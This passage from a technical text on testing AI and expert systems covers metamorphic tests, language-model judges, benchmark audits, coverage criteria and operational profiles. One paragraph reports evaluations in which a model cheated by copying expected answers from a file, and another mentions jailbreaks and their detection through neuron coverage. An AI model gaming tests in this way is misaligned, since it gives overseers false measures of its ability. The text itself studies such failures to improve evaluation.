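Disagreement between specialists was a bigger problem. On average, two of them agreed on whether a treatment was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. Two people answering at random, with the panel's overall rate of favourable ratings (428 of 800), would have agreed about 50% of the time. Such disagreement pulls all the scores towards the middle and makes it harder to tell a mediocre system from a good one. The student's low score suggests that the panel could recognise poor advice, but that score does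 little to help rank MYCIN against the doctors.

The same analysis scored the specialists against each other, using cases where their own recommendation matched one on the list. Half of them scored higher than any of the ten original sources of advice. MYCIN had therefore done as well as the doctors at Stanford, but not as well as the best specialists judging it.

When experts disagree, a system can pass their review and still disappoint its users. R1 was an expert system that configured VAX computers. A panel of experts reviewed its output until its developers considered it good enough for routine use. A year later, according to Rushby, a human expert was still modifying 40% to 50% of its configurations, and the original reviewers had turned out to disagree about the right way to configure a computer. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to know how many of the later changes corrected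 failures rather than reflecting one person's preferences.

### Relations between outputs

Some oracles don't require the tester to know the correct answer. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect.

Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester has no correct values to compare them with. With angles in radians, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x). If the program returns 0.841 for x = 1 and 0.836 for π − 1, at least one of the results must be wrong. If it returns 0.841 both times, the tester has learned less, because a program that doubled every sine would also give two equal results. A second relation exposes that fault: sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) must equal 1, but the faulty program's results give a total of 4.

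For a language model, the tester can change the wording. An agent should create the same calendar entry for "Book a meeting with Dana tomorrow at 3 pm" as for "Put Dana in my diary for 15:00 tomorrow". If the tester changes the time to 4 pm, the entry should be an hour later. The tester does not need to predict which tools the agent will use or what it will write to the user.

Gupta tested this kind of relation on 20 tasks, using changes such as synonyms, reordered conditions and irrelevant details. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model several generations old, succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with more heavily altered wording. Half the runs in each group included simulated faults in the agent's tools.

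This method gives a false alarm when the new wording changes what the user is asking for. If that happened in 5% of the altered runs, or 8 out of 160, it could explain more than half of the 14 extra failures. Before treating extra failures like these as a defect in the agent, a tester should have people compare a sample of the new instructions with the originals. The tester will also miss a failure if the agent misunderstands every version in the same way.

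Sensitivity analysis relies on the looser relation that a small change in the input should make only a small change in the output. Rushby recommended it because AI systems can be unstable, and because testers can get more information from the few cases that experts have judged by varying them, with little extra effort. He acknowledged that the assumption is sometimes wrong. Two patients with superficially similar symptoms may need very different diagnoses, although one would expect some further evidence to distinguish them.

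Testers can also vary the numbers inside a system. Most of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported or counted against a conclusion. The doctors and programmers who wrote the rules had estimated many of these numbers, so critics could reasonably ask how much the advice depended on them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, two Stanford researchers, tested this in 1979 by rerunning the ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for instance, each positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With two intervals, a factor of 0.8 became 1 and a factor of 0.2 became 0.

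| Intervals on the scale | Cases where the list of suspected organisms changed | Cases where the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The group concluded that the exact factors mattered less than the content of the rules. That answers the critics' question for these ten cases, but it doesn't show that the treatments were right, because a system can give the same bad advice even when its numbers change. The treatments were also more stable than the diagnoses, since one drug often works against several organisms. On the coarsest scale, a tester who compared only the treatments would have noticed a change in three cases and missed it in six.

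### A language model as judge

These methods are of limited use for judging the quality of a letter to a landlord, and human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use one language model to grade another's outputs. A model can grade thousands of answers in the time a specialist needs for a few. However, the grader may have learned the same errors as the model it grades, especially if both were trained on similar text, and it will then miss the failures those errors cause. When it compares two answers, it may also favour whichever comes first. Testers can detect this by swapping the answers and checking whether its preference stays the same, which is a metamorphic test of the grader.

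Judging a test result also requires knowing whose requirements to apply. Zhao points out that an email's factual claims may be objectively right or wrong, while an acceptable tone depends partly on the user. Model judges may disagree even with a written standard, as Zhang and colleagues found when they used three models to apply OpenAI's Model Spec.

A judge that seems accurate can give a misleading failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 1% of demands, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 3% of the good outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are failures and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 297 of the 9,900 good outputs, for a total of 387. The measured failure rate is therefore 3.87%, almost four times the true rate, and about 77% of the flags are false.

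The same judge would be much more useful for a poor system. If 40% of the outputs were failures, the judge would flag 3,600 real failures and 180 good outputs, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be false. An oracle that is good enough for a system that often fails may therefore become inadequate as the system improves. The judge also obscures differences between good systems. If one system fails on 1% of demands and another on 2%, the judge flags 3.87% and 4.74% of their outputs, so the second system looks only slightly worse.

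If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the measured rate. The measured rate consists of the failures that the judge catches plus the good outputs that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true failure rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 0.01, or 1%.

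The formula only works if the judge flags a larger share of failures than of good outputs. Testers must also know both of the judge's error rates, which usually means having people assess a sample of outputs carefully enough to be more accurate than the judge. The error rates must be the same for the outputs under test as for that sample. They may change if a new version of the system writes longer answers or fails in subtler ways than the old one.

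When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected failure rate. A measured rate of 3.87% implies a true failure rate of 1% if the false-alarm rate is 3%, but 0.43% if it is 3.5% and 1.57% if it is 2.5%. At 4%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible. An estimate of the false-alarm rate from 1,000 good outputs would typically be off by about half a percentage point, so it could not reliably distinguish these cases. The detection rate matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected estimate would rise only from 1% to 1.13%.

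It may therefore be better to use the judge as a filter. In the example, people could review all 387 flagged outputs and discard the 297 false alarms. That would leave 90 real failures and an estimate of 0.9%, slightly below the true rate. Finding the ten missed failures would be laborious, because a reviewer would have to read, on average, about 960 of the 9,613 unflagged outputs to find one.

### When the benchmark is wrong

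Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic oracle. In 2026, audits of several prominent benchmarks found serious errors in their oracles, although people tend to treat the verdicts as facts.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and test cases check whether the change solves the problem. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those problems had test cases that rejected correct solutions.

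That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones where false alarms were most likely. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two defects can reinforce each other. If a test requires details specific to the original programmer's solution, a model that remembers that solution may pass, while a model that finds a different correct solution fails. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and again found the oracle at fault.

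FrontierMath shows that expert labels can also be unreliable. In this collection of very difficult mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, a program compares each answer with a recorded one. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch published a corrected version after addressing errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Few people can solve such problems, so few can notice that a recorded answer is wrong. The strongest evidence of such an error may be that a capable model repeatedly gives a different answer, but a tester who trusts the label will count that as a failure of the model.

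Even with correct labels, a test result can depend on how evaluators score cheating. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

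An agent cheats when it passes a test without doing the task as intended, for instance by copying the expected answer from a file. Counting such attempts as successes instead of failures raises the estimate for the same model by a factor of more than 23. METR did not consider the figures robust. More runs would not close the gap, because it comes from how success is defined. The testers would have to decide what the model is allowed to do, and then find a way to detect when it does anything else.

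## Choosing test cases and judging when there are enough

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to choose, and a good choice depends on the tests' purpose. Zhao distinguishes two purposes. In debug testing, testers look for failures so that programmers can remove the faults behind them. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as though it were already in service and check whether the results support a claim about its future failures. Similarly, a driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol that should resemble ordinary driving.

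The two purposes call for different cases because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Testers who concentrate on unusual inputs may therefore remove many faults but barely change how often users see a failure.

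Faults that rarely cause failures can still matter, because software may run on many machines and some failures are far more serious than others. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine would cause about two a year across 10,000 machines. Rushby suggests that testers who otherwise choose inputs to match real use should look for those that could lead to especially serious failures, and test them early.

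One set of tests can serve both purposes if the testers correct for the cases they have over-represented. Suppose difficult demands make up 5% of real use but half of 1,000 tests. If 20 of the 500 difficult tests fail and one of the 500 easy ones does, the raw failure rate is 2.1%. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.39%. The correction works only if the testers know how common difficult demands are in real use. Zhao considers benchmarks of difficult, hand-picked tasks closer to debug testing than to tests that reflect real use, so a model that fails 40% of such a benchmark may fail much more or less often for a particular user.

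### Three ways to choose, and no perfect place to stop

Random selection draws inputs with the probabilities they would have in real use. In functional selection, the tester uses the requirements to divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then takes a few from each, especially near the boundaries. If a warning must appear when a tank holds less than 600 kilograms, the tester might try 599, 600, an empty tank, a full one and a sensor that returns no reading. In structural selection, the tester examines the program's code to find inputs that make its various parts run.

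AI developers often lack the description of real use that random selection needs and the written requirements that functional selection needs. Structural selection needs only the program, which may be part of its appeal.

In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart tried to define a test set so thorough that passing it would guarantee a correct program. As Rushby explains, they wanted a selection rule with two properties. The rule is reliable if every test set that follows it gives the same verdict, and valid if, whenever the program is faulty, at least one such set reveals this. ("Reliable" here describes the rule and has nothing to do with the program's failure rate.)

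Suppose a program should double a whole number but squares it instead. It gives the right answer only for 0 and 2. The rule "test any one number" is valid but unreliable, because some choices reveal the fault and others don't. The rule "test 0 and 2" is reliable but invalid, because the program always passes. The rule "test any one number above 2" is both valid and reliable. But if a programmer repairs the squaring and accidentally makes the program return 3 for an input of 1, that rule will never reveal the new fault. Critics of the theory showed that a rule that is valid and reliable for every possible program must select every input.

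Testers therefore settled for coverage, the share of a given set of program elements or situations that the tests have exercised. Rushby describes a way to get it that takes little effort. In an experiment with ten programs, sets of random inputs, averaging 12.8 inputs each, exercised 92.8% of the branches on average. The researchers could then discard all but an average of 3.1 inputs per set without losing coverage. Rushby thought the idea worth exploring for AI software, where an expert may have to judge every output.

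### Coverage of code

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. Branch coverage requires them to make every decision come out both ways. If a program displays LOW FUEL when the tank holds less than 600 kilograms, one test at 500 kilograms can execute every statement. Branch coverage also requires a test at 600 kilograms or more, and only that test could reveal a fault that displays the message all the time.

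Path coverage requires the tests to follow every route through the program. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row create more than a million routes, and a loop can create infinitely many. Testers can make loops manageable by running them zero, one and many times. Data-flow criteria are another compromise. They require the tests to follow a value from where the program sets it to a place where the program uses it.

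Even complete path coverage can miss faults, because two inputs may follow the same path but only one may cause a failure. These criteria also cannot identify code that the programmer forgot to write. For example, tests could exercise every branch of TimSort's merging code without producing the unusual run lengths that expose its missing check.

The aviation standard DO-178B requires a stricter criterion for the most critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false question, and a decision combines conditions with words such as "and" and "or". The tests must make every condition and every decision both true and false, and must use every entry and exit point. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. In the usual form of MC/DC, this takes two tests that differ only in that condition and produce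 different outcomes.

Take the decision "A and (B or C)", where a warning should appear if the aircraft is airborne (A) and its left tank (B) or right tank (C) is low. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Airborne (A) | Left tank low (B) | Right tank low (C) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

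Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of B, tests 2 and 3 the effect of C, and tests 1 and 4 the effect of A. Three tests would not be enough. B can change the outcome only when A is true and C is false, so showing its effect requires tests 1 and 2. Showing the effect of C similarly requires tests 2 and 3. The aircraft is airborne (A is true) in all three of these tests, so showing the effect of A requires a fourth.

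Branch coverage would need only tests 1 and 4, and a program that ignored the right tank would pass both. Test 3 catches that fault. But all four tests would pass if the programmer wrote the decision so that the warning appears when exactly one tank is low. The warning would then not appear when both tanks are low. Only a test with both tanks low reveals this fault, and MC/DC does not require one. MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC typically needs about eleven tests.

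### Which methods find faults

Rushby ranked random testing as the most effective kind of dynamic testing, followed by functional testing and then path testing, but he recommended using all three. The case for random testing rests on IBM failure data, which suggested that it would improve reliability 30 times as effectively as structural testing. This figure comes from a calculation, 2 × 1,000 / 60, not from a direct comparison of the two methods. In the data, 2% of the faults accounted for 1,000 times as many failures as the 60% that users met least often.

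The case for functional over structural testing comes from experiments by William Howden, in which functional testing found about twice as many faults. Rushby thought three to one was a fairer ratio, because other methods would have found several of the structural tests' faults more easily. The ranking therefore combines a calculation about reliability with a count of faults, and neither directly compares random testing with functional testing. Howden also found more faults by static checking than by running the programs.

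MC/DC remains controversial because it is expensive. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, calls it "extremely costly" and says studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. He adds that even much weaker targets are hard to reach automatically. One technique that had proved good at exposing faults covered only 36% of the branches in a software component.

Dupuy and Leveson reported evidence in favor of MC/DC in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (2000). They added MC/DC tests to functional tests of a satellite's attitude-control software, and the added tests found important errors that the functional tests could not detect. The MC/DC work took about 40% of the total testing time. The criterion can therefore find serious faults, but a study of one satellite can't establish whether the team would have found more faults by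 spending that time on something else.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), a larger study, casts doubt on coverage as a measure of test quality. It generated 31,000 test sets for five programs and measured how many small artificial faults each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection, and stricter coverage criteria predicted it no better than simple ones. High coverage is therefore a weak reason to stop testing, though measuring coverage is still useful for finding code that nobody has tested.

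Programmers can also plant artificial faults to estimate how many real ones remain. In Rushby's example, they plant ten, and testing reveals 40 faults, including eight of the planted ones. If testing also found 80% of the real faults, the 32 it found came from a total of 40, so eight remain. The estimate is too low if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Rushby thought they probably are, because a small change to the code seldom behaves like a subtle mistake made early in design.

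### Rules that pre-empt other rules

A rule base has no fixed route from one rule to the next, so Rushby adapted the simplest coverage criteria for code. Rule coverage requires the engine to apply, or "fire", every rule in at least one test. Rule-outcome coverage requires each rule to fire in one test and not to fire in another. He left criteria for combinations of rules to future research.

The engine's strategy for choosing among applicable rules complicates both criteria. Suppose a cockpit adviser has a rule that recommends the nearest airport when fuel is low, and a more specific rule that recommends the next nearest when fuel is low and the nearest runway is closed. When fuel is low and that runway is closed, both rules apply. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how OPS, a language for rule-based programs, handles one common form of this conflict by picking the rule that matches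 more of the facts, on the assumption that this rule is meant for the particular situation.

The general rule then doesn't fire, even though its conditions hold. With a different strategy, the engine might fire it and recommend the closed runway. When the general rule doesn't fire, a simple record of rule outcomes looks the same as it would with plenty of fuel, although the two situations test different things. A new specific rule can also stop an old rule from firing in cases that earlier tests covered, which is a reason to repeat old tests after every change.

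If five rules apply at once, they can fire in 120 different orders. Rushby therefore proposed a test mode in which the engine would follow every successful sequence of rules instead of stopping at the first. Commercial engines in 1988 had no such mode, but some let the tester repeat each test under several strategies. Somebody should investigate when the answers differ, although more than one answer might be acceptable.

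### Fifty orders for R1

McDermott used OPS to build R1, the expert system whose configurations people were still changing a year after experts had approved it. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from about 420 components for a VAX computer, so most orders were unique. R1 added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. The first version, with about 250 rules, could configure simple orders. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

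Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders, in batches of ten. McDermott says that six experts checked the results, while Rushby later put the number at 12. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct, and all but two involved finer details than the human configurers worked out. After each batch, the developers corrected the mistakes and reran the misconfigured orders with the next batch. The experts were impressed, and Digital began to use R1 in January 1980.

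A year later, a human expert was still changing 40% to 50% of the configurations, and nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the machines followed R1's detailed layouts. McDermott later conceded, in a passage Rushby quotes, that R1 had "encountered only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders".

Rushby calls the selection naive because many of the orders were trivial and nobody had looked for difficult ones. This made it weak as debug testing. Recent orders make more sense for acceptance testing, because they resemble real use, but there were too few of them and R1 kept changing. According to Rushby, the plan had called for 50 new orders in every round, but the only fresh test of the nearly finished system was the final batch of ten. A system that got one order in four wrong would still have about a 6% chance of handling ten orders without a mistake.

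A typical configuration took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. The testers could not have covered all the combinations with any number of orders, but they could have used a list of the rules that had never fired to see which kinds of order to look for. Developers of expert systems often tested a handful of cases to show how well a system could perform. Rushby also suggests that they could run more tests if they looked for bad behaviour instead, because experts could skim many outputs for implausible answers without grading the quality of the good ones.

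### Coverage inside a neural network

Testers can learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. At each layer, the program multiplies the inputs by the network's parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function. When classifying medical scans, it performs the same operations on a healthy scan as on a malignant one, and the differences that matter are in the numbers it computes. A single image can therefore execute nearly every line of the code.

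Neuron coverage is an attempt to measure those differences. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and it counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the fraction of the network's neurons that at least one test activates.

Suppose a small network should return the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y, but never more than 10. One neuron outputs x − y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The other does the same for y − x, and the network adds the two outputs. If a neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold of 0, the test x = 3, y = 1 runs all the code but activates only the first neuron, so neuron coverage is 50%. Adding the test x = 1, y = 3 raises it to 100%. The network correctly returns 2 in both tests, but it returns 19 for x = 20, y = 1. Coverage also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were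 5, the same two tests would activate neither neuron.

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). Their program took several networks trained for the same task and altered inputs until the networks disagreed, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had not activated. It found thousands of incorrect behaviours in 15 networks, including driving systems that would have steered into guard rails. Because the program searched for disagreement as well as coverage, these results alone don't show that coverage helped.

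Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. Some divide the range of values that each neuron produces on the training data into sections and require the tests to reach every section. But Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues questioned neuron coverage itself in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified methods for generating misleading inputs to also increase neuron coverage. The resulting test sets revealed fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and concentrated on fewer output labels. A test set may therefore have high neuron coverage only because it contains strange images.

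Researchers have since applied these criteria to language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2025) found that neuron coverage differed significantly between ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The difference was large enough to help detect jailbreaks. Coverage is therefore a useful sign that an input is unusual, but it doesn't show that a set of tests is complete.

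Testers of language models can also measure coverage by functional selection, listing the tasks and kinds of language a model should handle and testing each. This needs no access to the neurons. Zhao warns that even broad coverage of tasks does not make a benchmark representative of anyone's actual use. A test set with equal numbers of legal, medical and cooking questions would poorly represent someone who asks only about cooking.

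### Combinations of circumstances for agents

An agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the request, the state of the records it works on and the responses of its tools, so testers need to combine these. Suppose a travel agent faces plain or altered wording, working or failing tools, and a request for either a direct flight or the cheapest one. There are eight combinations, but four tests can include every pair of circumstances:

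- plain wording, working tools, direct flight
- plain wording, failing tools, cheapest flight
- altered wording, working tools, cheapest flight
- altered wording, failing tools, direct flight

When test cases vary in ten ways, with two options for each, six tests can cover every pair of options, while covering every combination takes 1,024. Tests chosen to cover pairs can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as altered wording, failing tools and a search for the cheapest flight.

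ReliabilityBench, the benchmark in which Gupta tested how agents cope with changed wording, instead covered every combination of 20 tasks, three levels of wording and two levels of tool faults. Two agent designs attempted each combination twice, making 480 runs per model. Gupta did this with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and added 320 runs to study particular faults.

A program between the agent and its tools injected the faults by replacing some of the tools' responses. It could simulate a time-out, a refusal because of too many requests (a rate limit), an incomplete response, out-of-date data or a changed data format. At the level used in the experiments, it affected about 17.5% of tool calls. This method lets a tester check within minutes how an agent reacts to problems that might take months to occur in service.

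Gupta reports that rate limits lowered the success rate most. When they were the only fault, agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs, compared with 77 for a mixture of faults, 78 for incomplete responses and 79 for time-outs. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But Gupta also saw agents give up after a rate limit instead of trying again, so a developer knows what to repair even if the ranking is wrong.

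The comparison of agent designs has the same weakness. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and using tools, while Reflexion agents also review their failures and revise their approach. With Gemini and the original wording, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 77. With the most heavily altered wording, the figures were 72 and 69. Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust, but a lead of one to three runs is weak evidence. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a result that favors ReAct but is not conclusive.

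Repeated runs matter because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time on an identical request. Gupta uses pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row 43% of the time. Two attempts per combination can therefore miss many intermittent failures.

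Gupta advises developers whose agent scores 90% on an ordinary benchmark to expect 70% to 80% in production. The experiments don't support that forecast, because Gupta chose the frequency of tool faults and altered requests instead of measuring it in a real service. An agent whose tools fail in one call out of 1,000 would have a different failure rate from one whose tools fail in one call out of six.

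## Describing real use and reproducing it in tests

Tests can predict how often a system will fail in service only if the tester knows which demands the system will receive and how often each will occur. An operational profile records this information. John Musa, a reliability engineer at Bell Laboratories, introduced the method, and his 1993 article in *IEEE Software* became its standard account. In an interview quoted in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), he called the article the first full treatment of the subject outside a book.

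### Building an operational profile

In Musa's procedure, developers first list the kinds of customer who will buy the product, then the kinds of people who will use it. Next they list the system's modes, such as normal service, overload and maintenance, and the functions each group needs in each mode. Finally, they turn these functions into operations, the separate pieces of work the program carries out, and give each operation a probability.

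*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives an example adapted from an AT&T project. Subscribers to a telephone service enter phone numbers for where they expect to be during the day, and the service forwards their calls. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail.

| Operation | Probability |
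|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Check of part of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
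| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Developers can calculate such figures by multiplying simpler ones. In this table, voice calls make up 74% of operations, about 53% of voice calls are for subscribers with pagers, and about 44% of those calls are answered without paging. Multiplying the three gives 0.17, the third entry. Each factor could come from a different source, such as sales records for the pagers and call logs for the answers.

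Musa's team gave fax calls 15% of the test cases, to match their share of use. Allocating tests by use alone would give recovery from a hardware failure none of 1,000 test cases. But a service that performs five million operations a day would have to recover about five times a day, and a failed recovery could cut off every subscriber. Musa therefore also considered how critical each operation was.

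The conditions of use matter as well as the frequencies. Musa distinguished feature tests, which run each test case separately, from load tests, which run them together under the varied conditions of real service. Every feature test could miss a fault that appears only when a call arrives while the subscriber is changing the forwarding number.

For a new product, the probabilities are estimates. Musa described five levels of maturity in applying his methods. Organisations at the lowest level divide their tests equally among all functions except critical ones, so deleting a subscriber gets as many tests as the most common kind of call. Only organisations at the highest level measure the profile in service and use the results for the next similar product.

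### The same program with different users

Rushby's text editor has an eight-hour reliability of 0.97 for a secretary and 0.83 for a hacker, which shows how much the profile can matter. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the reliability over t hours is e^(−λt), so the secretary would see on average one failure every 263 hours (about 33 eight-hour days) and the hacker one every 43 hours (about five days). The average reliability, 0.90, is too low for the secretary and too high for the hacker.

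A language model's success rate can depend on its users in the same way. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested four models on two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading questions. One reading set, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the other, RACE-H, has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions.

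Suppose 80% of a user's questions are like BoolQ and 20% are like RACE-H. GPT-4o's expected success rate for that user is 0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2%, or 83.8%. For a user with the opposite mix, it is 62.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H, so its expected success rates are 88.8% for the first user and 85.2% for the second. GPT-4o would do better only for a user with fewer than about 3% of questions like RACE-H.

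The 55.2% may be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the same model, scored 82.0% on RACE-H, and the paper's text ranks the four models on that set differently from its table of scores. The example is therefore more useful for showing how the mix of tasks affects the overall result than as evidence of a weakness in GPT-4o.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not have records of real use, so in their main experiments they weighted each test set by its number of questions. With these weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5's raw scores average about 81%. For someone who asks only the two kinds of programming question, in proportion to their numbers in the test sets, the average is about 48%. An overall score therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmarks' creators happened to write.

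### Input spaces too large to map

An image classifier has no list of operations comparable to the call-forwarding service's eleven. One approach is to divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability that an input falls in each. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each input. If each measurement is divided into ten intervals, two measurements give 100 cells and ten give ten billion. Even for tiny images of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, the number of possible images has 237 digits.

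The same paper suggests examining cells in order of probability, starting with the most likely, and stopping once they cover a chosen share of use. Suppose the examined cells cover 95% of use and the classifier fails on 0.1% of inputs in them. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.1%, if the classifier never fails on the remaining 5%, to about 5.1%, if it always fails there. Assessors who want to claim a rate near the lower figure need some other reason to trust the classifier on the remaining inputs.

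*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how developers can build a profile by starting with inputs from earlier applications, adjusting their proportions using specialists' knowledge, and adding simulated inputs. Nobody has to label the inputs, because a profile of medical scans, for example, needs to reflect which scans arrive, not which ones show a tumour. Developers can update the profile using the inputs that arrive in service. But the first version can be badly wrong if the earlier applications differed from the new one, or if the simulation left out something nobody had thought of.

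Zhao notes that the profile for a chat assistant may need to cover users' aims, languages, expertise and previous messages, as well as the documents they supply. The available records are incomplete. Privacy rules limit what developers can keep, some important groups of users send few requests, and the users who report problems may not be typical. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data of this kind, but an average over all of ChatGPT's users may be a poor guide to how the staff of one hospital would use it.

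When assessors can't justify exact frequencies, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If questions like those in RACE-H make up between 20% and 40% of a firm's use, GPT-4o's expected success rate is between 76.6% and 83.8%. A cautious firm would plan for the lower figure. Testing more questions of each kind would not narrow this range, because the firm would still not know how often it asks each kind.

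### New surroundings and deliberate attackers

An accurate profile can become outdated when the pattern of inputs changes, even if nobody changes the program. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) studies one that occurs when self-driving cars move to a new city.

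One way to estimate a car's probability of failure on demand is to divide driving situations into classes and test each class separately. If a class has passed t tests without a failure, its estimate is 1/(2 + t). The overall estimate is the average of the class estimates, weighted by how often each class occurs. Suppose wide roads have passed 898 tests and tight turns 98, which gives estimates of 1/900 and 1/100. In a city where 90% of demands involve wide roads and the rest involve tight turns, the overall estimate is 0.9/900 + 0.1/100, or 0.2%. In a city where half the demands involve tight turns, it is nearly 0.56%, although the car and the test results are the same.

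About 250 more successful tests on tight turns would bring the estimate back to 0.2%. Haensel and colleagues use a feedback loop to decide when such tests are necessary. All the cars send data to the manufacturer, which updates the profile and recalculates the risk. Pooling data from many cars reveals a shift sooner than watching one car would. The manufacturer can then run enough tests to keep the risk below a limit, or run a fixed number of tests where they reduce the estimate most.

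The method also accounts for rare hazards, such as a burst tyre, and for how severe the resulting accident would be. It assumes that these hazards are equally likely in every class of situation, which is doubtful because tyres may burst more often on rough roads. The group tested only the software that steers the car and controls its speed along a planned path. This software receives positions, speeds and directions, which are much easier to divide into classes than the camera images a car uses to recognise pedestrians.

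Attackers cause a different problem, because they choose demands that make the system fail. Suppose one ordinary request in a million triggers a certain fault in a chat assistant. If an attacker discovers the fault and sends enough requests that one in every 1,000 now triggers it, failures from that fault become about 1,000 times as frequent. This is hard to predict from past use, since the attacker may have had no reason to send such requests before. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim, which requires a threat analysis as well as a reliability estimate.

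### Different wordings of one request

A profile usually groups similar inputs as one demand. This is safe for a calculator that ignores spaces, because "17+25" and "17 + 25" always give the same result. A language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, so testing one wording does not show how the model handles the whole demand.

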